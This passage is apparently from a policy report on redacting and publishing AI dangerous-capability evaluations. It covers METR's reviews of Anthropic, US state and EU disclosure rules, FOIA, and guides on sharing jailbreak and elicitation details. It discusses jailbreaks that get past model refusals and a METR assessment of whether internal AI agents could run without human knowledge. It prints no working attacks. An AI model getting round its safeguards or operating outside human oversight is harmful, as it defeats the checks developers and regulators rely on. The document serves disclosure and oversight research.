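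The cuts affected important findings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers know what METR concluded and that it saw evidence, but they cannot examine that evidence to reach their own view.

METR, which had access to both versions, also compared their wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, though it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested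 that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

Anthropic's public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", accurately described its central estimate of 1.97, and its doubts about that estimate are some defence of the wording. But the same wording would also be true of a factor of 1.2, which would be far less alarming. A reviewer with only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

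METR could still publish an unwelcome conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, as the contrast between October and November shows. Anthropic removed nothing from the lightweight review, whose authors had seen little beyond the report itself, but removed a great deal from the assessment for which METR had seen the most. Readers need to know what the reviewer could see before they can take comfort from a statement that the company made no cuts.

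They should also ask who called for the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, may request an outside review of the August report, but it had not done so when the blogger thezvi wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. A reviewer appointed by such a body would depend less on the managers whose cuts they were checking.

### One report on four companies

METR tried a different arrangement in a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examines whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission.

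METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and could ask it to omit or anonymise others. METR wrote the public report itself and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits in response, but the companies had no right to approve the text.

METR's report opens with a summary statement that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. This is shorter than a list of cuts and reveals less. However, METR mentioned a cut only if it considered the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that companies removed several interesting supporting details without any note.

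The companies could also leave without public notice at any point before they approved the release of non-public information. Since the private reports came first, a company could have read METR's findings about itself and then withdrawn. Readers know that four companies finished, but not whether any others started. A bad result could therefore have gone unpublished without any redaction. METR could prevent this by naming the participants at the start, although some companies might then refuse to take part.

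Anonymising facts gives limited protection among only four companies, each of which can rule itself out.

METR acknowledged that its reliance on good working relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and that future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure.

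A commenter on METR's summary wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That is probably true as long as companies can refuse to take part. METR's candour helps readers allow for this dependence, but they still cannot know which cuts a more independent reviewer would have challenged.

OpenAI had more control over METR's earlier report on GPT-5, and reviewed it before publication in 2025. Sato, a METR staff member, listed the resulting cuts in an online forum: details and wording from a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. He wrote that the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. He considered the company's review reasonable because METR had not intended the report as formal oversight.

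The four companies had less power over METR's text than OpenAI had over the GPT-5 report, but readers learn more from Sato's short list than from the summary statement about what kinds of information are missing. An evaluator can both keep control of the text and list every type of cut, including those it considers unimportant.

### A reviewer's statement for the invented report

Suppose the evaluator's contract lets the developer redact non-public information. The developer uses this right to insist on merging the results for industrial control systems and network intrusion, which the evaluator wanted to publish separately. The public table shows a single score of 5 out of 14 for both.

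The outside reviewer tests whether the cuts matter by reading the public version and writing down answers to the main questions, then reading the full version and answering them again. If an answer changes, a cut is material.

| Question | Answer from the public version | Answer from the full version |
|---|---|---|
| How many tasks did the model solve? | 37 of 60, or 22 without the evaluator's tools | The same |
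| Did it find a real, unreported flaw? | The evaluator believes so | Yes |
| How well does it attack industrial control systems? | Probably not very well, since it solved 36 per cent of the combined tasks | It solved three of four, so it may be quite capable |

The reviewer first raises the merged score in private. If the developer has already announced the intrusion score, as in the earlier recovery test, merging the rows misleads ordinary readers without keeping the result from a careful attacker. If the developer still refuses to separate them, the reviewer could publish this statement:

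*I compared the full version of this report with the public version. The evaluator chose me and paid a fixed fee that did not depend on my findings. I read all the transcripts and examined the tools, but I did not repeat the tests.*

*The evaluator removed the description of one unrepaired flaw, the names of the products tested, a way around the model's safeguards, the code of its tools, working attack steps and the results by make of controller. It labelled each of these cuts. I found no unlabelled cuts except the combined score discussed below.*

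*I agree that publishing these details now would help attackers more than it would help readers. The evaluator also has a commercial reason to withhold its tools, and the label should say so.*

*Two of these cuts affect what readers can check. One of the four successes in finding unknown flaws depends on the missing description, which I have read and find convincing. The total of 37 depends on tools that readers cannot examine. Without them, the model solved 22 tasks.*

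*The developer required the evaluator to combine the results for industrial control systems and network intrusion. The score of 5 out of 14 is correct, but it understates the model's results on industrial control systems. This cut is material: I reached a more worrying conclusion about those systems from the full version, although the evaluator ran few tasks of this kind. The developer said that the separate score would attract attackers. I think operators' need for it is greater. I asked the developer to allow both scores, and it refused.*

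*The developer checked this statement for confidential information and removed nothing. It had no right to change my conclusions.*

The reviewer has to judge materiality separately for each conclusion that a reader might act on. A statement that no cut affected the report's main conclusion would be true, since the total of 37 is unchanged, but it would leave out any effect on the other conclusions. The contract should also count merged results and summaries as cuts, even though they leave no visible gap.

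If the developer struck out the paragraph about the combined score, the rest of the statement would make the report look more trustworthy than it is. The contract should let the reviewer withdraw the whole statement if that happens, and announce the withdrawal publicly.

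## What the law says about redacting AI safety reports

An outside reviewer's powers depend on a contract the developer can refuse to sign. But three US states now have laws that require AI developers to publish safety documents and that limit what developers may redact. In the European Union, developers that sign a code of practice give regulators a much fuller report than the public sees.

### The rule that three states share

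The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its transparency report must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

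A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as fully as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. The developer must keep the redacted text for five years.

*A. 9449*, the bill that amended New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, contains the same rule almost word for word, as does Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois act takes effect on the same day, but its audits start a year later.

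The main limit on these redactions is that they must be "necessary", which should rule out removing a whole page to protect one number. But the acts do not require a developer to weigh a redaction against the public's need for the detail, as the decision tree for map data does. A developer can therefore withhold a genuine trade secret no matter how much it matters to readers.

None of the acts allows a developer to redact a result to avoid embarrassment. But the acts require only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer can often leave an embarrassing result out without redacting anything. The developer then doesn't have to justify the omission or add a note explaining it. The main protection against misleading omissions is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which does not cover reasonable statements made in good faith.

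### What officials and auditors see

SB 53 does not give anyone outside the company the right to read the unredacted documents. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The state's Attorney General may have general powers to demand documents in an investigation, but SB 53 does not add any.

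An earlier California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), would have gone further by giving the Attorney General access to each developer's unredacted safety protocol. Governor Newsom vetoed it a year before the legislature passed SB 53. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* reports that critics had accused SB 1047 of imposing heavy-handed mandates.

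Under New York's act, similar summaries and incident reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and incidents must be reported within 72 hours. The office may consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It might use this power to ask for unredacted documents, although the act does not mention such documents.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires someone outside the company to read the full text. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor the unredacted version of everything it has published under the act. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer can make the auditor read the material on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking to protect secrets.

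The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the act that contains the redaction rule, so an auditor who has read the redacted text could report an unjustified redaction as a breach. But the auditor cannot order the developer to restore the text, and the developer publishes the audit report "with appropriate redactions", along with a summary of the findings. If the developer redacted the auditor's criticism of a redaction, readers would see only that more text had been removed.

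State officials receive the same redacted copy. They can ask for access to the audit report, but the act allows redactions there too. The act gives officials no right to obtain an unredacted audit report, but it exempts any they hold from the state's public records law. Illinois could therefore give them that right without writing new secrecy rules.

Employees may be more likely than officials to notice an unlawful redaction, since those who work on critical safety risks may know what it hides. California and Illinois protect these employees if they report a suspected breach of the law to the Attorney General. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), New York's final act contains neither whistleblower protections nor audits.

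All three states exempt incident reports and assessments of internal use from their public records laws. Officials will instead produce yearly reports with anonymised and combined information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few large developers, the companies may not stay anonymous for long. If an incident has been in the news, readers could match it to a company as easily as reporters matched the power grid penalty to PG&E.

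### Europe's fuller report to regulators

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) takes nearly the opposite approach. The chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* page. Companies can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

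A company that signs the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must give a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, by the time it puts the model on the market. The company can redact only what national security laws require, so it cannot withhold trade secrets from the regulator. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

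The report has to contain all evaluation results that help explain the model's systemic risks, the code's term for large-scale dangers. It also describes the tasks, scoring and elicitation method, and compares the scores with any available human baselines. The company adds at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. Random sampling prevents the company from picking only reassuring examples. Officials can also use the samples to check a summary against the underlying results, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey.

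The public receives much less. Signatories publish a summarised version where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken the safeguards if published, and the code does not require them to note each omission.

Readers in Europe therefore depend on the AI Office to notice a misleading summary. The office can start enforcing the rules for new models in 2026 and for existing models in 2027, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The office has had little time to show how closely it will read the reports.

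### The model of freedom of information law

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which has applied to federal agencies since 1967, gives readers more ways to challenge a redaction. Anyone can request a record, and the agency may withhold only information covered by one of nine exemptions, which include properly classified national security information and confidential business information.

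In 1974, Congress required agencies to release "any reasonably segregable portion" of a record after removing the exempt parts. If two pages of a 100-page report contain trade secrets, the agency normally has to release the other 98. It can withhold more only if it cannot reasonably separate the harmless text from the secrets. It also has to indicate how much it deleted and under which exemption, at the place of the deletion if possible, unless doing so would reveal something protected.

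A requester who disagrees can appeal within the agency and then go to court. The agency must justify the redaction to a judge, who decides the matter afresh and may read the withheld text in private. This takes time and money, and judges often defer to agencies on national security. Most of the information can still stay secret, as happened with the names of the penalised power companies.

| | California and New York | Illinois | EU code | FOIA |
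|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a cut | Developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | For the AI Office, national security laws only; for the public, also commercial sensitivity and the effectiveness of safeguards | Nine exemptions |
| Duty to explain | Character and justification, as far as is safe | The same | None for each omission from the public summary | Amount and exemption, at the place of the cut if possible |
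| Retention | Five years | Five years; for the audit report, as long as a model is deployed plus five years | Ten years for model documentation | Under separate records laws |
| Who can see the full version | Nobody outside by right | Auditor | AI Office | A judge, in private |
| Who can challenge a cut | Attorney General | Attorney General; the auditor can report a breach | AI Office | The requester |
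| Penalty or remedy | Up to $1 million per violation in California; in New York, $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Court order to release the text, and sometimes legal costs |

The ten-year period in the table comes from the code's separate Transparency chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* summarises. The state penalties apply only to large developers, which the acts define as those with yearly revenue of more than $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue. New York originally planned penalties ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

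The state acts don't expressly require developers to release every part of a report that can reasonably be separated from the redacted material, although a court might read that duty into the word "necessary". They also give readers no way to appeal a redaction. New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits under their acts, and in California only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. The Attorney General has to judge from the public version whether a redaction is worth challenging, which is difficult without knowing what the developer removed.

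FOIA covers government records, while the AI acts make private companies publish documents they could otherwise have kept secret. That difference may justify different grounds for redaction, but it is a weaker reason to let a company alone decide whether its redactions meet them.

### The dispute over broad grounds

Developers' best argument for broad grounds for redaction is that commercial and public dangers can overlap. Anthropic used this argument to defend its cuts to METR's November assessment. Developers can also point out that foreign governments and criminals can read a public document. The California legislature accepted part of this reasoning for reports that officials hold, finding that releasing those reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

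Narrow grounds for redaction might also make the published documents worse. The acts require only summaries, so a developer that could not redact a sensitive passage might never write it down. Readers would then get neither the passage nor a note explaining why it was withheld.

Critics worry about who applies the grounds for redaction. The law firm Akerman observes that California and New York have no clear way yet to verify that a developer follows its own safety framework. The same gap affects redactions. "Trade secrets" is especially flexible, because a developer can argue that almost any detail of how it trains or tests a model has commercial value.

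Even if developers are right about the grounds for redaction, critics have the stronger case that someone should check the redactions. An official could read the missing text on the company's premises without exposing it to competitors, and Illinois already accepts that arrangement for auditors. Broad grounds for redaction would matter less if someone with the power to object could see each cut.

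### Which cuts in the invented report have a ground

The state acts regulate documents that a developer publishes to comply with them. The hypothetical evaluator is not a frontier developer, so it could publish its own report without following the redaction rule. The rule could apply, however, if the developer includes the evaluation in the longer document that serves as its transparency report.

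| Cut | Possible ground in the state acts |
|---|---|
| Unrepaired flaw, name of the product and list of products tested | Public safety, until customers have installed the repair |
| Way around the model's safeguards | Public safety; probably the developer's cybersecurity too |
| Working attack steps and results by make of controller | Public safety |
| Confidential details of the model's training | The developer's trade secrets |
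| The evaluator's tools | Public safety, while they would still help an attacker |
| Score of 22 without the tools, if the developer removed it | None |
| Separate score for industrial control systems | Public safety in theory, but weak; none if the reason is bad publicity |

The acts protect only the developer's trade secrets, so the evaluator's commercial interest in its tools does not by itself justify a redaction. If the developer holds the tools under a promise of secrecy, it might argue that publishing them would break trade secret law. The label should then give that reason rather than public safety.

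Once the flaw is repaired, public safety no longer justifies hiding it, but the acts set no date for restoring redacted text. They require the developer to keep the description for five years but don't require its release. Holding anyone to publication on day 150 would still require the evaluator's announced schedule and its hash.

The acts are least useful against the combined score of 5 out of 14, the only cut the outside reviewer found material. None of them defines "redaction", so the developer could claim it only merged two rows and removed nothing. The ban on misleading statements might not apply either. Under the acts, a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Expert help to a human attacker counts only for chemical, biological,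 radiological or nuclear weapons. Even a model that is very good at helping someone break into a waterworks could therefore fall outside the definition.

The EU code includes help with large-scale cyberattacks among its systemic risks, so the developer would have to give the AI Office the separate score of three out of four. It might also have to disclose the unrepaired flaw. If the ten flaw-finding tasks count as one evaluation with one transcript each, a random sample of five has a 50 per cent chance of including the transcript that describes the flaw. Even if the sample missed it, the developer would have to send that transcript if it materially affected the understanding of a risk. The evaluator had planned to keep these steps from regulators. Since the code has no public safety exception for the AI Office, the developer should ask for a secure channel and warn the manufacturer before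 sending the report.

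## Publishing AI dangerous-capability evaluations

State laws and the EU code determine who must publish something about a dangerous-capability evaluation, but developers and evaluators choose most of the public wording. Three voluntary guides address the contents of these publications item by item.

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 guide covers only biological evaluations and sorts information about them into three tiers by who may read it. Tier 1 is public. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. Tier 3 is limited to those responsible for the model's safety, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency.

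STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, lists 28 items that a report on a chemical or biological benchmark should contain, each with a minimum and a fuller version. A developer can withhold a sensitive detail without losing marks if it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that party's statement about it.

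*What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the broadest advice, covering evaluations of every kind. It comes from the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES Network), through which government AI institutes cooperate.

| Part of the report | Frontier Model Forum | McCaslin and colleagues | AAIMES Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Public in outline; detailed interpretation for trusted networks | Public, with the evidence and what would have changed it | Public, with its limits |
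| Scores | Public in outline; in full for public benchmarks | Public, with uncertainty, number of runs and a comparison | Public, with confidence intervals |
| Test tasks | One public example, hazardous details removed | At least one public example with an answer | Public description; hazardous tasks and most of the test set held back |
| Elicitation | Trusted networks; perhaps the effort and general approach in public | Public list of methods; sensitive details to an independent party | Public settings and prompts, unless they would help misuse |
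| Safeguards | Specific weaknesses private until fixed | Public list of active safeguards and of attempts to get past them | Ways around them for trusted parties only |
| Threat model | Full version for trusted networks | Public outline of the attacker, route and capability | Public statement of the risk tested |

The guides agree more than they disagree, but their defaults are opposite. The Forum would share an item more widely only with high confidence that doing so will cause no harm, while the institutes maximise transparency by default. The Smyth Report's rules differed from those for map data in the same way. This difference decides close cases, because the Forum's rule is to not share an item more widely if there is any serious doubt about harm.

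### Conclusions and scores

Under the Forum's tiers, the public learns the overall level of risk, with and without safeguards, while trusted experts also get the reasoning that connects the results to that level. McCaslin and colleagues want much of that reasoning published too. The two positions can be reconciled fairly easily, because a developer can publish its rule for setting the risk level without saying which stage of a weapons project the model makes easier. That detail might help an attacker a lot, but a rule such as "We would have raised the risk level if the model had beaten human experts on two of these tests" gives an attacker no help.

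Some of the experts the Forum consulted want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need to be able to check the claim and the results of a test the model failed contain less that anyone could misuse. Once a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that evaluators may publish little beyond the risk level. This is sensible, but if safe models get twenty pages and dangerous ones get a paragraph, readers can infer the result from the report's length before anyone states it. An evaluator can avoid this by setting the report's format before the test.

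Most of the facts readers need to interpret a score, such as its confidence interval, are harmless to publish. The AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. For the invented model's score of 37 out of 60 tasks, the interval is about 48 to 74 per cent.

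An easier test format can hide an improvement between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 model and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent when asked for one correct answer to each question. The test's designers later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. OpenAI stated which format it used, but few readers would have known what difference it made.

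The Forum also wants evaluators to name the model they tested. It makes an exception for an unreleased model if the results would significantly increase biological risk, since attackers would then know which model to seek out.

### Test tasks

All three guides allow redacted or artificial examples. The Forum asks for one question from each benchmark, with hazardous specifics such as the name of a virus removed. McCaslin and colleagues add that the developer should say whether the example is typical. They list their sample question at the 54th percentile for difficulty, so readers know it is near the median.

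For the invented evaluation, a public example could look like this:

*A simulated waterworks uses a [make and model removed] controller. The model starts from an office computer on the same network and has to change the speed of one pump without the operator's password. [Attack steps removed, about 400 words.] This task is of typical difficulty for its category.*

A reader can now judge how closely the test resembles a real attack.

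Publishing even harmless tasks can cause contamination, in which test questions enter the training data of later models and those models do well because they have seen the questions. The invented evaluator cleared its 36 tasks on explaining code and finding known flaws for publication because attackers would gain little from them. The tested model solved 28 of these and 9 of the remaining 24. If a later model memorised all 36 and still solved only 9 of the other 24, the total would rise from 37 to 45, or from 62 to 75 per cent, without any gain in ability.

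The AAIMES Network concludes that evaluators have to withhold a large part of a test set to prevent contamination, although nobody has settled how large. If a model does much better on the published tasks than on the hidden ones, contamination is a likely reason. The hypothetical evaluator therefore publishes only four of its 36 tasks in full and stops using those four in later tests. The label on the other tasks should say that they are withheld to prevent contamination, because readers would otherwise assume that they are dangerous.

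### Elicitation, transcripts and threat models

Deciding what to publish is hardest for elicitation, because the details readers need to judge a score can also help attackers. The Forum's compromise is to publish the amount of effort, such as the hours spent, and general principles, such as whether the model could use tools.

An evaluator can also publish the effect of a method without publishing the method itself. In a made-up example by McCaslin and colleagues, one model scores 47.3 per cent under standard conditions and 52.6 per cent with better supporting software. It reaches 63.7 per cent when it also gets more resources and the evaluator counts the best of five answers. These scores show that the result depends heavily on elicitation, but they include no instructions for reproducing the elicitation. The invented evaluator does the same by publishing 22 alongside 37.

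Some elicitation details carry no risk, such as the number of attempts allowed, which belongs in every public report. Stein-Perlman (2025) notes in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score with several attempts allowed.

None of the guides lists full transcripts among the things to publish. But a few transcripts from harmless tasks are useful, since they show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the test was faulty.

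Opinions differ more about threat models, which describe who might attack, by what route and with what help from the AI model. The Forum would share complete threat models only with trusted experts, and would keep those for the gravest threats mostly private. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025), a paper about software product security, argues instead for publication, because outside readers may notice a threat the maker has overlooked, and because a threat removed from the public text looks like one the maker forgot. A published threat model can name a defence without giving its details.

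Publishing details works well for software, because the maker can fix a gap that a reader points out, but nobody can issue a fix for a newly described route to a biological weapon. An outline is enough for most public purposes. For example, one of the STREAM examples describes a small group of novices with about $15,000 who try to make a dangerous pathogen. Readers learn what the test was for, but not how the group would proceed.

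### Weak safeguards

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. Under the Forum's tiers, a specific jailbreak stays private until the developer has fixed the weakness it exploits or a set time has passed, such as 12 months. The AAIMES Network proposes sending jailbreak methods to developers and government institutes, and warns evaluators to consider what readers could infer from the material that is still published.

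*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) shows these principles in use. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI tests, tried known jailbreaks on eight models that anyone can download. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08 per cent to 18.65 per cent under attack.

| Published | Withheld |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade and how much worse it did under attack | Each model's results for each kind of harm or attack |
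| Results for each kind of harm, with all eight models combined | The prompts, and which attacks went with which prompts |
| Results for each broad category of attack, with all eight combined | The specific attacks and the code for them |
| Scoring rules and the scoring system's measured error rate | The models, prompts and thresholds inside the scoring system |

Readers can therefore learn which model was worst at resisting attacks overall and how often the eight models together gave unsafe answers about weapons, but not which model did worst on weapons. MLCommons keeps the complete evidence for authorised auditors and researchers, and one member organisation has reviewed the attacks.

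Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm. They asked how severe and widespread that harm could be, whether the content had any lawful use, and whether attackers mainly lacked information or materials. For weapons capable of mass harm, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than the combined figure. For child sexual exploitation, they expect to publish results for each model, because specialists told them this would help organisations that respond to abuse.

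They also had a statistical reason. The scoring system still made too many errors, and each kind of harm had only 24 starting prompts, so they could not give a proper margin of error for a single model. One member organisation had suggested that results this sensitive should not appear without a margin of error. A wrong figure could unfairly brand a model as dangerous or safe.

The statistical reason is stronger than the security one. The benchmark uses only known kinds of jailbreak and the models are free to download, so a capable attacker could make the comparison without MLCommons. A buyer who wants to avoid the weakest model is less likely to have the skill to do this. The overall average also conceals large differences between models. Under attack, the three smaller models got worse by about 21 percentage points on average, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers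 than before.

### ARC Evals and Auto-GPT

Evaluators faced these choices before any of the guides existed. In 2023 ARC Evals, the group that became METR, tested whether AI agents could carry out realistic tasks on their own. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take a series of actions. The group published its results and a separate explanation of the risks of publishing them.

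ARC Evals had a specific reason to worry about publishing. OpenAI had described some of the group's earlier tests in the GPT-4 system card, which reports the model's safety testing. Toran Bruce Richards says that reading the description inspired him to write Auto-GPT, a popular program that turned language models into agents. ARC Evals thought something similar would soon have appeared anyway, since another agent tool, LangChain, was already under development independently.

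The group removed complete transcripts of its agents' work and detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. It offered researchers a way to request more and planned to share some of the material with AI companies and policymakers. Its best guess was that publishing more would have reduced risk overall and that most of the people affected would have approved. But it chose caution because some reviewers of the draft had significant concerns, there had been little public debate, and its analysis was at an early stage. It said it might release more later.

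Publishing that reasoning was unusually open, and it lets readers disagree with the decision. The redactions addressed the danger less well, because Richards had needed only a general description and the 2023 report still contained one. Removing transcripts may slow down someone who wants to copy an agent, but it doesn't stop readers from learning that agents are worth building.

### What developers publish now

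By late 2025, the largest gaps were missing tests and methods, which redaction labels would not reveal. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI named the biological tests they had run. Meta wrote that it had tested for help with weapons but disclosed no methods. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mentioned neither biological nor cyber tests in their reports.

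Anthropic's 2026 documents show how a leading developer words its conclusions. For chemical and biological weapons, the company separates "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known weapons, from "CB-2" capabilities, which concern new ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it had not reached CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

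Publishing such a frank conclusion seems right. An attacker may find it somewhat encouraging that the model would be useful without its safeguards, but still has to obtain a version without them. Governments and vaccine makers learn that the margin has become thin.

The September card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, treats cyber skills similarly. Anthropic calls them the strongest models for cyber work it has released. The card names tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and reports that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the cyber tests it covers. On wider questions of risk, it refers readers to the August report, whose redactions METR has reviewed.

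Comparisons with other models are safe to publish because they reveal no method, but they can be uninformative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable one. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. Readers who want to know how dangerous Opus 5 is have to look up Anthropic's conclusion about Fable 5, which, for chemical and biological weapons, was much less clear than the comparison between the two models.

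McCaslin and colleagues foresaw this problem, which they called "ratcheting". If each model only has to be no worse than the last, nobody may notice that the absolute level has become dangerous. They prefer to compare models with human experts, whose performance is a steadier reference point than the latest model's. Under their standard, only what a developer puts in the report itself counts, so that readers find all the evidence in one place.

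### Do the results support the conclusion?

Stein-Perlman reviewed the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025. He complained mainly that the companies published scores and a reassuring conclusion without explaining how the scores led to it. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI placed it just below its "high" risk threshold and did not say what result would have put it above. An OpenAI model also solved 70 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking exercises, and again readers could not tell what score would have counted as dangerous.

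Reed and colleagues found the same gap more systematically, by comparing three detailed reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have overturned its conclusion. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had no human scores for comparison. When the researchers added scores from other sources, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. All three reports predate STREAM, so the comparison cannot show whether the standard has changed anything. The three researchers had also helped to write STREAM.

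The usual argument against publishing more detail is that it would help attackers. This is convincing for two items, elicitation and jailbreak tests. The Forum makes the argument about elicitation, and the AAIMES Network warns that publishing jailbreak tests in full would give the public a step-by-step guide to misusing the tested models.

Security is a poor reason to omit a human baseline, a threshold, who paid for a test, or what would have changed the company's conclusion, because these details give an attacker almost nothing. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how much context they gave, on a scale of 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how the developer had chosen and paid them.

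One reader of Stein-Perlman's post offered a better defence of the companies. The reader argued that a high threshold may be correct because tests require little long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model can beat experts on a test and still be of limited use in practice. This may be right, and a company that believes it can write it down so that others can check whether later models still have the same limits.

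Weak elicitation is a harder problem because the critics and the security argument are both right about it. Stein-Perlman describes how other researchers used better elicitation to raise one score on Meta's cyber tests from 5 to 100 per cent. Meta's model turned out not to be dangerous, but its low scores were not evidence of that. Only someone who sees the method can catch such an error, which is the best argument for STREAM's rule that an independent party must examine whatever is withheld from the public.

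### How well the older precedents fit

The decision tree for map data works well for scores. Like the existence of a power station, a score is a general fact that many people need and few can exploit. The tree works less well for methods, because they can often be reused on other models. A guard's timetable is useless at another plant, but a prompt that defeats one model's refusals may defeat those of several others, and good elicitation software will often work on next year's model too. A reviewer should therefore count the models a method is likely to work on, including future ones, as the earlier calculation counted 200 industrial sites.

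RAND's test of whether information is available elsewhere still applies, but the answer can change sooner for an AI model than for a platform, whose position stays on nautical charts for decades. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers and users very often find new ways to improve a model's performance after its release. In one of their examples, the developer expects a sizeable gain within three to four months. The hypothetical evaluator planned to reconsider its secret tools once a year, but every three months would be better.

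Software disclosure is the closest match for the flaw in the commercial product. It is also a fair match for a jailbreak on a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the details can be published once the developer closes the gap. The comparison is weaker for a model that anyone can download. People will keep using copies that the developer cannot repair, so a deadline of 90 days or 12 months may pass without making publication any safer. The comparison is also weaker for capabilities, because they are not flaws. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in waterworks is doing what it was trained to do, so waiting for a deadline will not bring a fix.

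The power plant totals are a worse guide for publishing AI evaluations. They conceal which plant did badly, but a report on an AI model usually has to name the model to be useful to a regulator or a customer. Grouping results is more useful below that level, for individual tasks or makes of equipment.

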